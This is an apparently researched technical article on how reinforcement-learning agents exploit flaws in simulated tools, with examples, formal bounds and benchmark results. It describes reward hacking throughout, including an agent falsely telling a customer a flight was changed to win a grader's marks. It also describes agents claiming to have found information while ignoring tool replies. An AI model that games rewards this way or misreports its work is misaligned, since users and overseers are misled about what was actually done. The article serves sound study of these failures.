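# How Agents Learn to Exploit Simulated Tools During Reinforcement Learning

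## Training a tool-using agent without its real tools

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to search a website, query a database, run a program or book a ticket. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and a training algorithm strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that received a high reward. In much of this training, a substitute for the real tools answers the agent's calls. The substitute is either a second language model that writes plausible replies or a small program that uses made-up data. Substitutes make mistakes, and some let the agent earn reward for an action that the real tool would reject. Training can then make the agent more likely to repeat that action.

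### The training loop

An AI agent that handles customer service for an airline might be asked to move a customer's flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The model being trained is called the policy, and it chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. It starts with the customer's request and a description of each tool, which gives the tool's name, arguments and reply format. The policy writes a tool call, such as a search for the customer's bookings. Software passes the call to the tool and adds the reply to the text the policy can read. The policy then writes another call, perhaps to change the date of a booking, and continues until it declares the task finished or reaches the step limit. One complete attempt, including its actions, replies and final reward, is called a rollout.

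The agent usually receives its reward at the end of a rollout. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a training recipe from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the reward is 1 if the rollout's format is correct and the task is complete, and 0 otherwise. The system can check completion by comparing the database with the correct end state or, for coding tasks, by running tests. A learning algorithm (commonly GRPO, which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task) then adjusts the policy to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. The updated policy then attempts new tasks.

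A single reward therefore covers the whole rollout, so any bad call in a rollout that scores 1 is credited along with the good ones. *Klear-AgentForge* adds a second reward for single turns, given only when a call exactly matches a reference call, including every argument. This would catch a wrong booking code regardless of the tool's reply, but it works only on tasks where the developers already know the right sequence of calls.

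### Why developers replace the tools

Reinforcement learning requires many attempts. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained a fairly small shopping agent with 16 tasks per update and eight attempts at each, or 15,360 attempts over 120 updates. Running these on a live shop would be slow and expensive, the shop might limit the rate of calls, and the purchases would be irreversible. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, give the example of an agent deleting an item on a real website, and point out that most environments have no reliable way to return to the same starting point, which every new attempt needs. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, add that live services are unstable and raise privacy risks.

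*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a pair of simulator models from Alibaba's Qwen team, explicitly gives control, rather than cost reduction, as the reason for simulating tools. Developers can instruct the simulator to return an intermittent error, or a partial result that forces the agent to ask again. This lets them expose the agent to conditions that a live service seldom produces on demand.

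### Two kinds of substitute

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts substitutes for real tools by what computes the result of an action. A language-model simulator uses a language model, which outputs the new state directly, while a mock backend uses a program, often one that a language model wrote beforehand. Usage varies, and *Klear-AgentForge* uses "mock backends" for both.

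*Qwen-AgentWorld* is a language-model simulator. It predicts the text that the environment would return, based on its instructions, the interaction history and the agent's latest action. Its developers trained it on more than ten million recorded interactions in seven domains, including tool calls, terminals and web pages. DreamGym, which Chen and colleagues built at Meta, predicts the reward as well as the environment's response.

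Such a simulator need not store anything. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, show how this works with a food-delivery app. When the agent first asks to see the shopping cart, the simulator makes up five items with prices. The agent removes two of them, asks again, and gets a cart with the other three. The cart exists only in the transcript, and it stays consistent only as long as the simulator reads the transcript correctly. (Lee and colleagues use their simulator to produce demonstrations for the agent to imitate, with no reinforcement learning, but the replies come about in the same way.)

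A mock backend keeps records that tool calls can read and change. *ToolVerse* (2026) used descriptions of existing tools to generate Python functions that query or update a small database of users, orders, tickets or reservations. It ran syntax checks and unit tests on the functions and discarded about 20% of the toolsets, mostly because the original tools depended on outside services, live data or side effects that a simple database could not imitate faithfully. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) goes further and has a language model invent the whole application, first its data format and then the functions that act on the data.

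Some simulators are hybrids, such as the one by Yue and colleagues, which combines fixed rules and stored replies with a fine-tuned language model. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) gives the usual view of the two pure kinds, which is that language-model simulators scale easily but hallucinate and lose track of state, while code behaves consistently but typically takes a lot of engineering. Code can still be consistently wrong, as the airline example shows.

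### A flight change with an invalid booking code

Suppose the agent skips the search for the customer's bookings and invents a six-character booking code that matches no reservation. The airline's real service looks up the code, finds nothing and returns an error. The agent then has to do the search, or it fails the task.

A language-model simulator may have no reservation records to check a booking code against. It has only the tool's description, the call and the transcript so far, so if the code looks plausible, a confirmation is a very natural thing to write next. Strict instructions don't necessarily prevent this. Lee and colleagues instruct their simulator to return an error when a call is malformed or clearly infeasible given the earlier calls, but a well-formed code that no earlier reply has mentioned is arguably neither. Simulators do sometimes report success when the real tool would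 fail. *EnvSimBench* (2026) asks language models to predict the results of 400 tool calls whose true results come from running the code. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted "Workout scheduled successfully" where the program had returned a failure. *EnvSimBench* describes that case as rare.

Errors in the mock backend are harder to notice. Its function for changing a flight writes the new date to the reservation stored under a given reservation code. In Python, writing to a dictionary entry that does not exist creates the entry. Unless the function checks that the code exists, it will respond to an invalid code by creating a new reservation and reporting success. A unit test that uses only valid codes will not catch this.

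Whether the agent benefits depends on the scoring. A check that tests only whether the customer has a Thursday flight may accept the stray reservation. A check that compares the entire database with the correct end state will reject it because the Tuesday booking is still there, so the missing line gives the agent a misleading reply but no reward. A language-model simulator may have no database to compare. In that case, a model scores the agent by reading the transcript and may accept the confirmation it contains.

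### What counts as simulator exploitation

Simulator exploitation is behaviour that meets three conditions:

1. The simulated result differs from real execution, meaning what happens when the same actions run in the real tool or in the reference program that the simulator imitates.
2. The difference raises the reward.
3. Training makes the behaviour more frequent.

Each condition requires different evidence. Researchers can check whether the simulator differs from the real tool by repeating the recorded actions in real execution, and can then compare the two rewards to see whether the difference benefits the agent. To show that the policy has learned to exploit the difference, they need to count how often it does so at several points in training. If it guesses booking codes in one rollout out of twenty at the start and in ten out of twenty later, and the simulator keeps accepting them, the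 evidence is fairly strong. A programmer who reads the code may find a missing check that training could exploit, but that doesn't yet show what any policy has learned.

The condition about reward matters because much simulated content is false but harmless. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that when a simulated weather tool reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle, the truth of the report matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, and reads the answer properly. Chen and colleagues similarly hold that training does not need a perfectly realistic environment. That seems right for the weather query, since the false temperature doesn't reward a mistake. The invented flight confirmation does harm because it hides an error in the skill the agent is supposed to learn, which is passing the right argument.

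*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical definition of a related idea, model exploitation. Write *J*(π) for the average total reward that a policy π collects, with later rewards discounted. A simulator is exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

*J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>sim</sub>(π′) while *J*<sub>real</sub>(π′) > *J*<sub>real</sub>(π).

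Suppose π guesses the booking code, while π′ looks it up and succeeds 80% of the time both in the simulator and with the real airline. π′ sometimes fails because looking up the code takes more steps and it can pick the wrong booking from the list. Guessing succeeds 95% of the time in a lenient simulator but almost never with the real airline, so the simulator ranks π above π′ even though π′ works better in reality. This definition describes the simulator, so it holds even if no training run finds the guessing policy, and the condition about frequency makes it a claim about learning.

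A policy can learn to exploit a simulated tool without intending to, and without knowing that it is in a simulation or that the simulation has a flaw. If it guesses a code once, perhaps because it misread the request, and gets a reward, the algorithm makes that choice slightly more probable next time. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces the problem to the optimizer, with no adversary needed.

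### Cases that look similar

A simulator that makes random errors does not necessarily teach an agent to exploit them. If it wrongly confirms one flight change in twenty, regardless of the code it receives, careful and careless policies get the same unearned reward on average over many rollouts, so neither gains an advantage. But random errors can still make training unstable, as *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes. The same call in the same situation can get different replies, so one update encourages an action and another discourages it. The paper's remedy is to give the simulator access to its earlier replies.

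Even a consistent simulator error can leave the policy unchanged. When Mao and colleagues replayed simulated shopping rollouts in the actual shop program, they found 434 groups of eight attempts with at least one wrong result. In 12 of these groups, every result was wrong in the same direction. For instance, the simulator counted eight purchases as successes, but all eight failed in real execution. Because the rewards within each of these groups were equal, the algorithm did not favor any attempt over the others. False failures, which are rollouts that the simulator fails but real execution passes, also did not spread. In training on the simulator alone, they stayed between 8 and 12 per 1,024 rollouts from update 30 to update 75.

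An agent can also deceive only the grader. For example, the airline's service correctly rejects the code, but the agent tells the customer that the flight has been changed, and a language model that grades the closing message awards full marks. This is reward hacking, the exploitation of a faulty reward, because the simulated tool's reply was accurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the same distinction. It defines reward hacking by comparing two reward functions in one environment, and model exploitation by comparing two environments under one reward function. It also proves that any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking, but that the reverse does not hold. In practice, the distinction is less clear when one model both writes the tool's replies and awards the score, as in DreamGym. The score is then part of the simulated result, so an agent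 that learns to obtain a false score is exploiting the simulator.

"Tool-call hacking", a term from Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Proof-of-Use*, is the behavior most easily mistaken for simulator exploitation. They studied research agents that search for information before answering a question and are rewarded for correct format and a correct answer. Such an agent can earn the reward by making well-formed calls and ignoring the results when it answers. After Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools, it sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages. This imbalance is weak evidence by itself, since search may just have been the most convenient tool. A second test gives more direct evidence. When they replaced the text of a tool's reply with the single word "content", DeepResearcher still stated that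 it had found the information. They print one example and report the same pattern across queries.

In this case, the agent would earn the same reward for ignoring the tools' replies even if they were all accurate. Ma and colleagues limit the claim to retrieval tools, because a program that crashes or returns a wrong number is harder to ignore. Two other papers report related habits. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that often answers before using its image tools. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents learned to call a tool in response to superficial cues in the prompt, but only once they could already use that tool reliably.

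*Proof-of-Use* remedies this by making the policy depend on what it reads. After each tool reply, the policy must state whether the reply helped and cite the passages it relied on. During training, the system swaps some cited passages for unrelated text and rewards the policy if its confidence that the reply helped falls. The policy is also rewarded when the cited evidence supports its answer, though this reward is gradually replaced by one for correctness alone. Judged by a language model, the resulting agent scored 67.2 on the question set HotpotQA and 78.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 61.7 and 67.4 for the retrained DeepResearcher. The agent also had a head start from demonstrations by GPT-5, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap, but an agent trained on the demonstrations alone scored only 45.5 and 41.9.

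The same remedy would do nothing for the airline agent. That agent may read the invented confirmation with perfect attention and believe it.

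## Why reinforcement learning seeks out a simulator's errors

When a policy trains in a simulator, the learning algorithm receives only the simulated reward. The average of that reward combines what the policy can really do with the simulator's mistakes:

*J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) = *J*<sub>real</sub>(π) + Δ(π)

The simulated return of a policy π is its real return plus Δ(π), the average error, meaning simulated reward minus real reward. The algorithm raises this sum and has no information about the two parts separately. If a change to the policy raises Δ by ten points and lowers real return by five, simulated return rises by five points, so the algorithm makes the change.

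*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) expresses the gap Δ exactly as a discounted sum of the simulator's errors over the steps that the current policy takes in the real environment. Each error includes the mistake in the immediate reward and the effect of a wrong next state on later reward. A simulator's overall error therefore depends on the policy. Mistakes in situations that the policy never reaches add nothing to Δ, but they begin to matter if training makes those situations common. For example, leniency about invented booking codes adds nothing as long as the airline agent always looks the code up.

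More training does not remove a simulator's systematic error. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) train agents that write and run machine-learning experiments, and use a language model to predict each experiment's score. They treat the predicted score as the true score plus a bias plus random noise, where the bias is the error that remains after averaging many predictions for the same attempt. They prove an upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. One part of that limit shrinks with every update, and the part due to noise shrinks if the updates are smaller. The part due to bias does not depend on the number or size of the updates. It grows with the square of the largest bias on any possible attempt, including attempts that the policy rarely makes at first.

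### A rare behaviour takes over

Suppose an agent has two ways of doing a task. Behaviour A succeeds half the time, and the simulator labels it correctly. Behaviour B is a shortcut that really succeeds 10% of the time, but the simulator labels it a success 70% of the time. If those labels include all of B's real successes, the simulator mislabels 60% of the attempts that use B. At the start the agent uses B in 5% of attempts, so only 3% of all labels are wrong.

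Write *b* for B's share of attempts. Then

*J*<sub>sim</sub> = 0.5(1 − *b*) + 0.7*b* = 0.5 + 0.2*b*

*J*<sub>real</sub> = 0.5(1 − *b*) + 0.1*b* = 0.5 − 0.4*b*

and the error Δ is 0.6*b*. Every attempt that moves from A to B raises simulated success and lowers real success by twice as much.

Under a very simple learning rule, developers train each new policy to imitate only the successful attempts from the previous round. Each behaviour's share then grows in proportion to its simulated success rate, so the ratio of B to A rises by a factor of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 per round and B takes over.

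| Round | Share of B | Simulated success | Real success | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 51% | 48% | 3% |
| 5 | 22% | 54% | 41% | 13% |
| 10 | 60% | 62% | 26% | 36% |
| 15 | 89% | 68% | 14% | 53% |
| 20 | 98% | 70% | 11% | 59% |

A developer who watched only the simulated success rate would see it rise steadily towards 70% while real success fell towards 10%. With correct labels, the same rule would cut B's share from 5% to about 1% in a single round. With the simulator's labels, GRPO also increases B's share, though at a different speed, because B's attempts score above the average.

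The size of the simulator's error on B matters less than how B ranks against A. If the simulator accepted B only 45% of the time, it would still mislabel 35% of B's attempts, but training would discard B because A would still score higher. False failures tend to become rarer during training, because the policy uses a good method less when the simulator wrongly fails it, although the agent then loses a useful method. This is consistent with the shopping agent of Mao and colleagues, whose false successes multiplied during training while its false failures stayed rare.

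The example keeps both success rates fixed, but in real training the agent also gets better at A. If A's success rate passes 70% while B is still uncommon, B stops spreading and then declines. The shortcut is therefore most likely to take over on tasks where real skill improves slowly.

### Why accuracy on old rollouts is a poor guide

In round 0, when the policy uses A in 95% of attempts, the simulator's labels are 97% accurate. They would be 40% accurate for a policy that always used B. If the developers had checked only rollouts without B, they would have measured 100% accuracy.

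Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, measured this effect in simulated robots, using a learned model of the robot's physics. They trained the model on data from one policy, then kept improving the policy without retraining the model. The model's error rose as the policy moved away from the original. It rose more slowly when the model had been trained on more data, so a well-trained simulator does generalise to behaviour close to its training data.

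They also prove a guarantee of the form

*J*<sub>real</sub>(π) ≥ *J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) − *C*

where *C* grows with the model's error on the old data and with the distance between the old policy and the new one. If the policy has changed, *C* is positive even for a model that makes no errors at all on the old data. An improvement in the simulator guarantees a real improvement only if it exceeds *C*.

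Later guarantees have the same structure. Chen and colleagues prove that gains in their simulator, DreamGym, carry over to the real environment, minus penalties for errors in the simulated rewards and state changes, provided that each update keeps the policy close to the previous one. *Deep SPI* (2025) uses data from the old policy to bound the gap for a new policy, if the importance ratio (the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's) stays below 1/γ, where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.99, no action's probability may grow by more than about 1% of its old value. By comparison, B's share in the table above grows by more than a third in the first round.

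These results are useful for single, small updates. A long run in a frozen simulator involves many such updates, which together can take the policy far outside the range the original data cover. The guarantee then no longer holds unless someone measures the simulator's error again on rollouts from the new policy.

### One false success in a group of eight

In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training mathematical reasoning, the advantage of attempt *i* within its group is

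*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − μ) / σ

where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt's choices more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. For rewards of 0 or 1, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, simplifies the formula. If a fraction *p* of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each failure has −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

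If two of eight attempts at one task really succeed, *p* = 2/8. If the simulator also accepts one of the six failures, *p* rises to 3/8.

| Attempt | Advantage with correct rewards | Advantage with one false success |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two real successes | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The failure that the simulator accepts | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Each of the other five failures | −0.58 | −0.77 |

One wrong label changes all eight advantages. The false success now gets exactly as much encouragement as each real success, and each real success gets about a quarter less than it should. (Mao and colleagues' code uses a slightly different standard deviation and gives longer attempts more weight, so its numbers would differ a little.)

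A false success has even more influence when the agent cannot yet do the task. If all eight attempts fail and the simulator labels them correctly, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. If the simulator wrongly marks one as a success, that attempt gets an advantage of √7 (about 2.65) and is the only one reinforced. GRPO gives rare successes extra weight by design, as Mroueh points out, which helps when the successes are real.

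Mroueh also derives the policy that each GRPO update would produce if it exactly solved its optimisation problem, which includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The solution multiplies the probability of every rewarded output by the same factor and that of every unrewarded output by a smaller one, so real and false successes get the same boost. Mroueh proves that repeated updates settle at a higher success rate than the reference policy had. But "success" here means a reward of 1, so in a simulator the proof shows only that simulated success increases. The penalty can slow exploitation by keeping the policy near its starting point, but it restrains useful changes too.

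Under this formula, a group of eight false successes leaves the policy unchanged because every reward equals the mean, which makes every advantage zero. But a single wrong label in one of Mao and colleagues' shopping groups changed the advantages by 0.82 on average. Equal rewards can still do harm when only some of the labels are wrong. If two attempts really succeed and the simulator also accepts the six that failed, the agent doesn't learn to favor the two real successes.

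### How the possible gap grows with the number of steps

Errors in a tool's replies can add up over a long task. Suppose a rollout has *H* tool calls and a single final reward between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, after the same history and the same call, the simulator's reply differs from the real one with probability at most *e*. (Formally, *e* is the total variation distance between the two distributions of replies, which is the smallest chance of disagreement that any pairing of their random draws allows.)

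Now run the same policy in the simulator and with the real tools, side by side, using the same random choices. The two rollouts stay identical until a reply differs. The chance of a first difference at any one step is at most *e*, so the chance of a difference somewhere in *H* steps is at most *He*. If no reply differs, the rewards are equal, and if one does, the rewards differ by at most 1. Therefore

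|*J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) − *J*<sub>real</sub>(π)| ≤ *He*

This is a simple case of a lemma from Janner and colleagues that the drift between two processes after *t* steps is at most *t* times the error per step. With *e* = 1% and 15 calls, the most that Mao and colleagues' shopping agent may make, the gap can be up to 15 percentage points. With 100 calls the bound reaches 100 points, the largest gap possible, so it no longer limits the gap.

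The bound assumes that *e* is the error rate under the policy being evaluated. In the earlier example, a policy that always uses B has a gap of 60 points, which over 15 calls requires an error of at least 4% per call. Suppose it is exactly 4%. Averaged over the original mix, where B is 5% of attempts, the error is 0.2% per call, and *He* is 3 points. A developer who measured *e* on the original rollouts and applied it to the final policy would underestimate the gap by a factor of 20.

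It also assumes that identical rollouts receive identical rewards. If a language model assigns the simulated reward, its mistakes add to *He*. To be useful, *e* should count only differences between replies that could change a later action or the reward. Counting every harmless change of wording would put *e* close to 1 for most language-model simulators.

Even then, *He* is an upper bound, and the actual gap can be far smaller. When Mao and colleagues replayed 512 simulated shopping rollouts in the real shop program, 456 of them reached pages whose clickable options differed from the simulated ones, but only 11 of the final rewards changed.

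Comparing two policies doubles the possible error, because the simulator may overrate one and underrate the other. A policy is guaranteed to be better in reality only if it leads by more than 2*He* in the simulator. Ariq and Ahmad point out that this requirement is often too pessimistic, because errors that affect both policies equally cancel out. For example, a simulator that scores every policy 20 points too low still ranks them correctly.

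Researchers have proved similar bounds for discounted rewards since Kearns and Singh's "simulation lemma" of 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the original bound is too loose to be informative at discount factors common in practice, and gives the tightest possible bound. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this tighter bound to derive a "safe horizon" within which a relaxed form of exploitation, with some tolerance for error, cannot occur.

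### Model exploitation before language agents

The problem is much older than language-model agents. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* traces it to work by Jakobi and colleagues in 1995, and the term "model exploitation" to Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018. The setting was model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a predictive model of its environment and uses the model to plan or practise.

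*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) studied how small errors compound when a model's predictions become its own inputs. In the test game, a spaceship fires at targets with moving bullseyes. The model receives only the current image, so it lacks the information to predict which way a bullseye will move, but it can predict everything else perfectly. The version with the lowest single-step error is useless for planning. When it misplaces a bullseye, it produces an image unlike any in its training data, which makes its next prediction worse. After a few steps the targets tend to disappear. Another version makes the same errors on real images but recovers from its own mistakes, and it works well enough for planning. No policy gains from the first version's prediction failure, since vanishing targets offer no reward, but the failure shows that single-step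 accuracy can be a poor measure of a simulator that runs for many steps.

Janner and colleagues responded by keeping simulated rollouts very short and starting them from real states. On one of their robots, the policy's simulated and real returns agreed closely, with no sign of exploitation, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to its limit for language agents by cutting each simulated branch to a single decision, which removes the need for a simulator.

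*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that developers cannot rule out exploitation for large sets of policies. If policies may act differently at different steps, the simulator must reverse the real order of at least one pair of policies, unless it ranks them all as reality does or they all score the same in either the simulator or reality. The theorem does not establish how large the reversal is or whether training would ever find it.

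The experimental evidence is mixed. Ariq and Ahmad trained 45 policies on each of two simulated robot tasks and ranked them with a learned model. The model's ranking agreed well with the real one (rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80). They then used the model to pick the best policy from pools of different sizes. Picking the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to select one that is too high by chance, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. As the pool grew from 8 to 32 policies, the shortfall from the best available policy rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale in the walking task, but in the running task it was tiny and shrank.

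They also continued training ten policies per task inside the frozen model. Real return fell by 22.4 on the running task and 28.5 on the walking task. Simulated return, which training was supposed to raise, fell less, by 4.6 and 17.5, so the error term Δ grew. Ariq and Ahmad rightly decline to call this exploitation. A policy can get worse simply because a flawed simulator does not register the damage, so a drop in real performance is not enough to show that the policy has found an error that raises its simulated return.

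### The comparison with learned reward models

A similar problem arises when chatbots are trained on human preferences. Developers often fit a reward model that predicts which answers people will like, then optimise the chatbot against it. The reward model's score is again the true value plus an error, and Yang and colleagues note that true performance gets worse when training relies too heavily on an imperfect reward model. Mroueh writes that rewards from a fixed check, such as matching a known answer, are more resistant, though earlier work found reward hacking there too when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy was weak.

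Errors in a simulated tool can affect the agent at more points than errors in a typical reward model. The reward model scores a finished answer, whereas the simulated tool replies at every step, and the agent uses each reply to choose its next action. A false confirmation in step 3 can lead the agent to skip steps 4 to 10. However, developers can usually run the tool being simulated to find the correct result, while no such reference program exists for human preferences.

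Simulator errors also differ mathematically from reward errors. Return depends linearly on the reward function but not on the probabilities of the environment's responses. For a finite list of policies, under mild conditions, there is always an imperfect reward function whose ranking of the policies differs from the true ranking only in which policies tie, so it never reverses a pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the same conditions do not guarantee an imperfect simulator with this property.

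Simulated users fall between the two cases. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant in conversations with a language model that played the user, with other language models as judges. The assistant's simulated reward rose, but when 283 people compared assistants, it beat the untrained version only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. Suh and colleagues attribute this to unrealistic behaviour by the simulated user. An assistant trained the same way, but with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, beat the untrained version 58.1% of the time.

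## Where language-model simulators go wrong

A language-model simulator can write a convincing confirmation of a flight change without determining how the call would change the airline's records. In most set-ups it has to infer those records from the conversation, and it may lack information about the rules that the real service enforces. It also processes the agent's call as language, so wording that a program would ignore may change the outcome. Researchers have directly measured errors in the replies and the records, but the evidence on missing rules is partly indirect, and the effect of wording on simulated tools is inferred from related cases.

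### A correct reply with the wrong state

*EnvSimBench* scores a simulator's reply separately from its prediction of the tool's state (the data it stores) after the call. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini made up to 30 calls in each of 191 small programs, and the benchmark's developers recorded the state before and after every call. They selected 400 calls from 167 of the programs. Of these, 20 fail and 80 succeed but change nothing, as a search would. Another 50 make one or two changes to the state, 200 make three to six, and 50 make seven to twelve.

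The simulator receives the tool's source code, the call and the state before the call. It must write the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The reply and the list are scored separately, and each must exactly match what the program produced. Seven models were tested with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

| Model | Reply correct, no change due | State correct, no change due | Reply correct, change due | State correct, change due |
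|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 100% | 69% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83% | 100% | 64% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 100% | 76% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 100% | 73% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 99% | 12% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68% | 99% | 21% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 77% | 100% | 82% | 21% |

All seven models got the state right almost every time when nothing should change, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something should. With one change, state accuracy ranged from 36% to 72%. With five, no model got above 4%. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the number of changes grows, because some large updates are repetitive. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar counts as ten changes that all follow one template.

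One call in the benchmark checks a one-time password and requires five changes to the state. Six of the seven models wrote the correct reply, but none updated the state correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 all updated the same three fields and missed the verification flag and the timestamp. GPT-5.4 listed no changes.

These errors are hard to notice because the reply looks right. On calls with three or more changes, 50% to 64% of the state failures by DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still came with a correct reply. That range may be too low, because the paper's breakdown by number of changes gives mostly higher figures for these models (58% to 90% at three to six changes, except Gemini's 23% at six).

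When a simulator gives a correct reply but records the wrong state, the error does no harm until something later depends on that state. It can then help or hurt the agent. Suppose the agent pays with a gift card, and the simulator confirms the payment but does not reduce the balance. The agent can now spend the same money twice. If the simulator instead fails to record the purchase, the agent may fail a task that it did properly. *EnvSimBench* cannot show which happens more often, because each sample is a single call. The paper also describes the agent's reward as intact while the state is silently wrong. That is plausible, but the benchmark does not test it, because it involves no agent in training and no reward.

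### How much of this is strict scoring

Exact matching makes some replies look worse than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15% on the replies to failed calls, mostly because it returned the bare error message without its structured wrapper. MiniMax-M2.7 often did the same with success messages. The low reply scores of these two models are therefore a poor measure of how well they understand the tools.

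The state score has a similar problem with values that exist only when the program runs, such as timestamps. In the password example, Qwen3.5 found all five fields but missed the clock time by 34 seconds, which counts as a failure. For the six models with a reported figure, such values occur in 23% to 28% of the state failures on calls with three or more changes. Counting all those failures as successes would raise the six models' scores on these calls to only about 30% to 42%. Strict scoring therefore explains some of the failures, but real omissions explain more. Where a call should have added something new to the state, such as a log entry, the models left it out in 68% to 79% of the failures.

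Step-by-step reasoning helped little. On calls that should change something, it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's state accuracy from 10% to 19%, but moved the other six models' accuracy by less than three percentage points. Newer models may do better.

Some groups are small. Only 20 calls failed, and some of the highest change counts have only four to six samples, so one answer there can move a score by about 20 points. The developers later built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes from zero to twelve. It confirmed the drop in state accuracy, which was 53% to 81% with one change, 22% to 39% with two and 1% to 6% with five.

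The most important limit of *EnvSimBench* is that it gives the simulator the true state and the tool's code before every call. Many simulators used in training have neither and probably track state less accurately, but *EnvSimBench* doesn't test this because it has no condition without the state and code.

### What happens after an invalid call

The airline example depends on a simulator that accepts an invalid booking code. In *EnvSimBench*, all seven models correctly predicted that the state would stay the same for all 20 failed calls, so a simulator given the reservation table and the booking function would probably reject the invented code too.

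A result of 20 out of 20 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The models also tend to predict too few changes, which lowers their scores on successful calls but raises them on failed ones. Their replies are better evidence. Excluding Claude, which had a formatting problem, the models reproduced the program's exact error message in 80% to 95% of cases.

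Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTools*, found similar accuracy with a simulator that works from a description of each tool and a record of the current situation. They checked 200 of its replies by hand, including replies to calls with missing arguments, contradictory values or nonexistent users, and 94% were right. On 20 tools from another benchmark, whose true behaviour comes from program code, the simulator agreed with the code in 151 of 161 calls. Most of the mismatches came from the order in which the code ran its checks. The simulator can still be too lenient. In one printed example, it accepted a report request whose start date was later than its end date.

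Simulators can also be too strict. One *EnvSimBench* call adds three wildlife sightings to a database, and the program accepts all three. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected valid latitudes, such as 38.75. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected a call to complete a task as "already completed", even though the state showed the task as "in progress".

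Language-model simulators are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict, so these tests do not show that they are lenient in general. However, training tends to make the lenient errors more frequent.

### Losing track of the state

A simulator that has only the transcript to work from can lose or alter facts that earlier actions established, a problem called state drift. For example, a cancelled booking might reappear ten calls later.

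Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models to simulate text environments by predicting their replies from the conversation so far. Seven agents attempted tasks inside the simulators, and the researchers repeated the agents' actions in the real environments. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the same agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. For the simulator built on Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio averaged 0.96 in a household game, 0.91 in a science game and 0.92 in a text adventure, but only 0.67 in WebShop, a simulated online shop with a very wide range of search results.

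A low ratio can mean that the simulator is harder to use than the real environment, not that it produces false successes. In WebShop, agents succeeded in 30% of real attempts and 22% of simulated ones, and 20% of the simulated attempts succeeded on replay, so the simulator mostly made the shop harder to use. In the text adventure, the simulator was too lenient. The weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded in 100% of simulated attempts, but only 69% worked in the real game. At least 31% were therefore false successes, although no agent had trained to produce them.

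Giving the simulator real information can reduce the drift. When Li and colleagues started the WebShop simulation from real search results, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reaches a similar conclusion from training results, and describes state as the bottleneck. Its developers trained an agent on simulated tool-calling tasks and tested it with real tools on two benchmarks, Tool Decathlon and MCPMark. When the simulator had no detailed instructions, the agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on Tool Decathlon and rose from 21.5 to 24.6 on MCPMark. With detailed instructions, the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8. The developers attribute the difference to better grounding. But the instructions also required the simulator to inject errors and withhold partial results, and described the final state that the task required, so the comparison cannot show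 how much knowing the state helped on its own.

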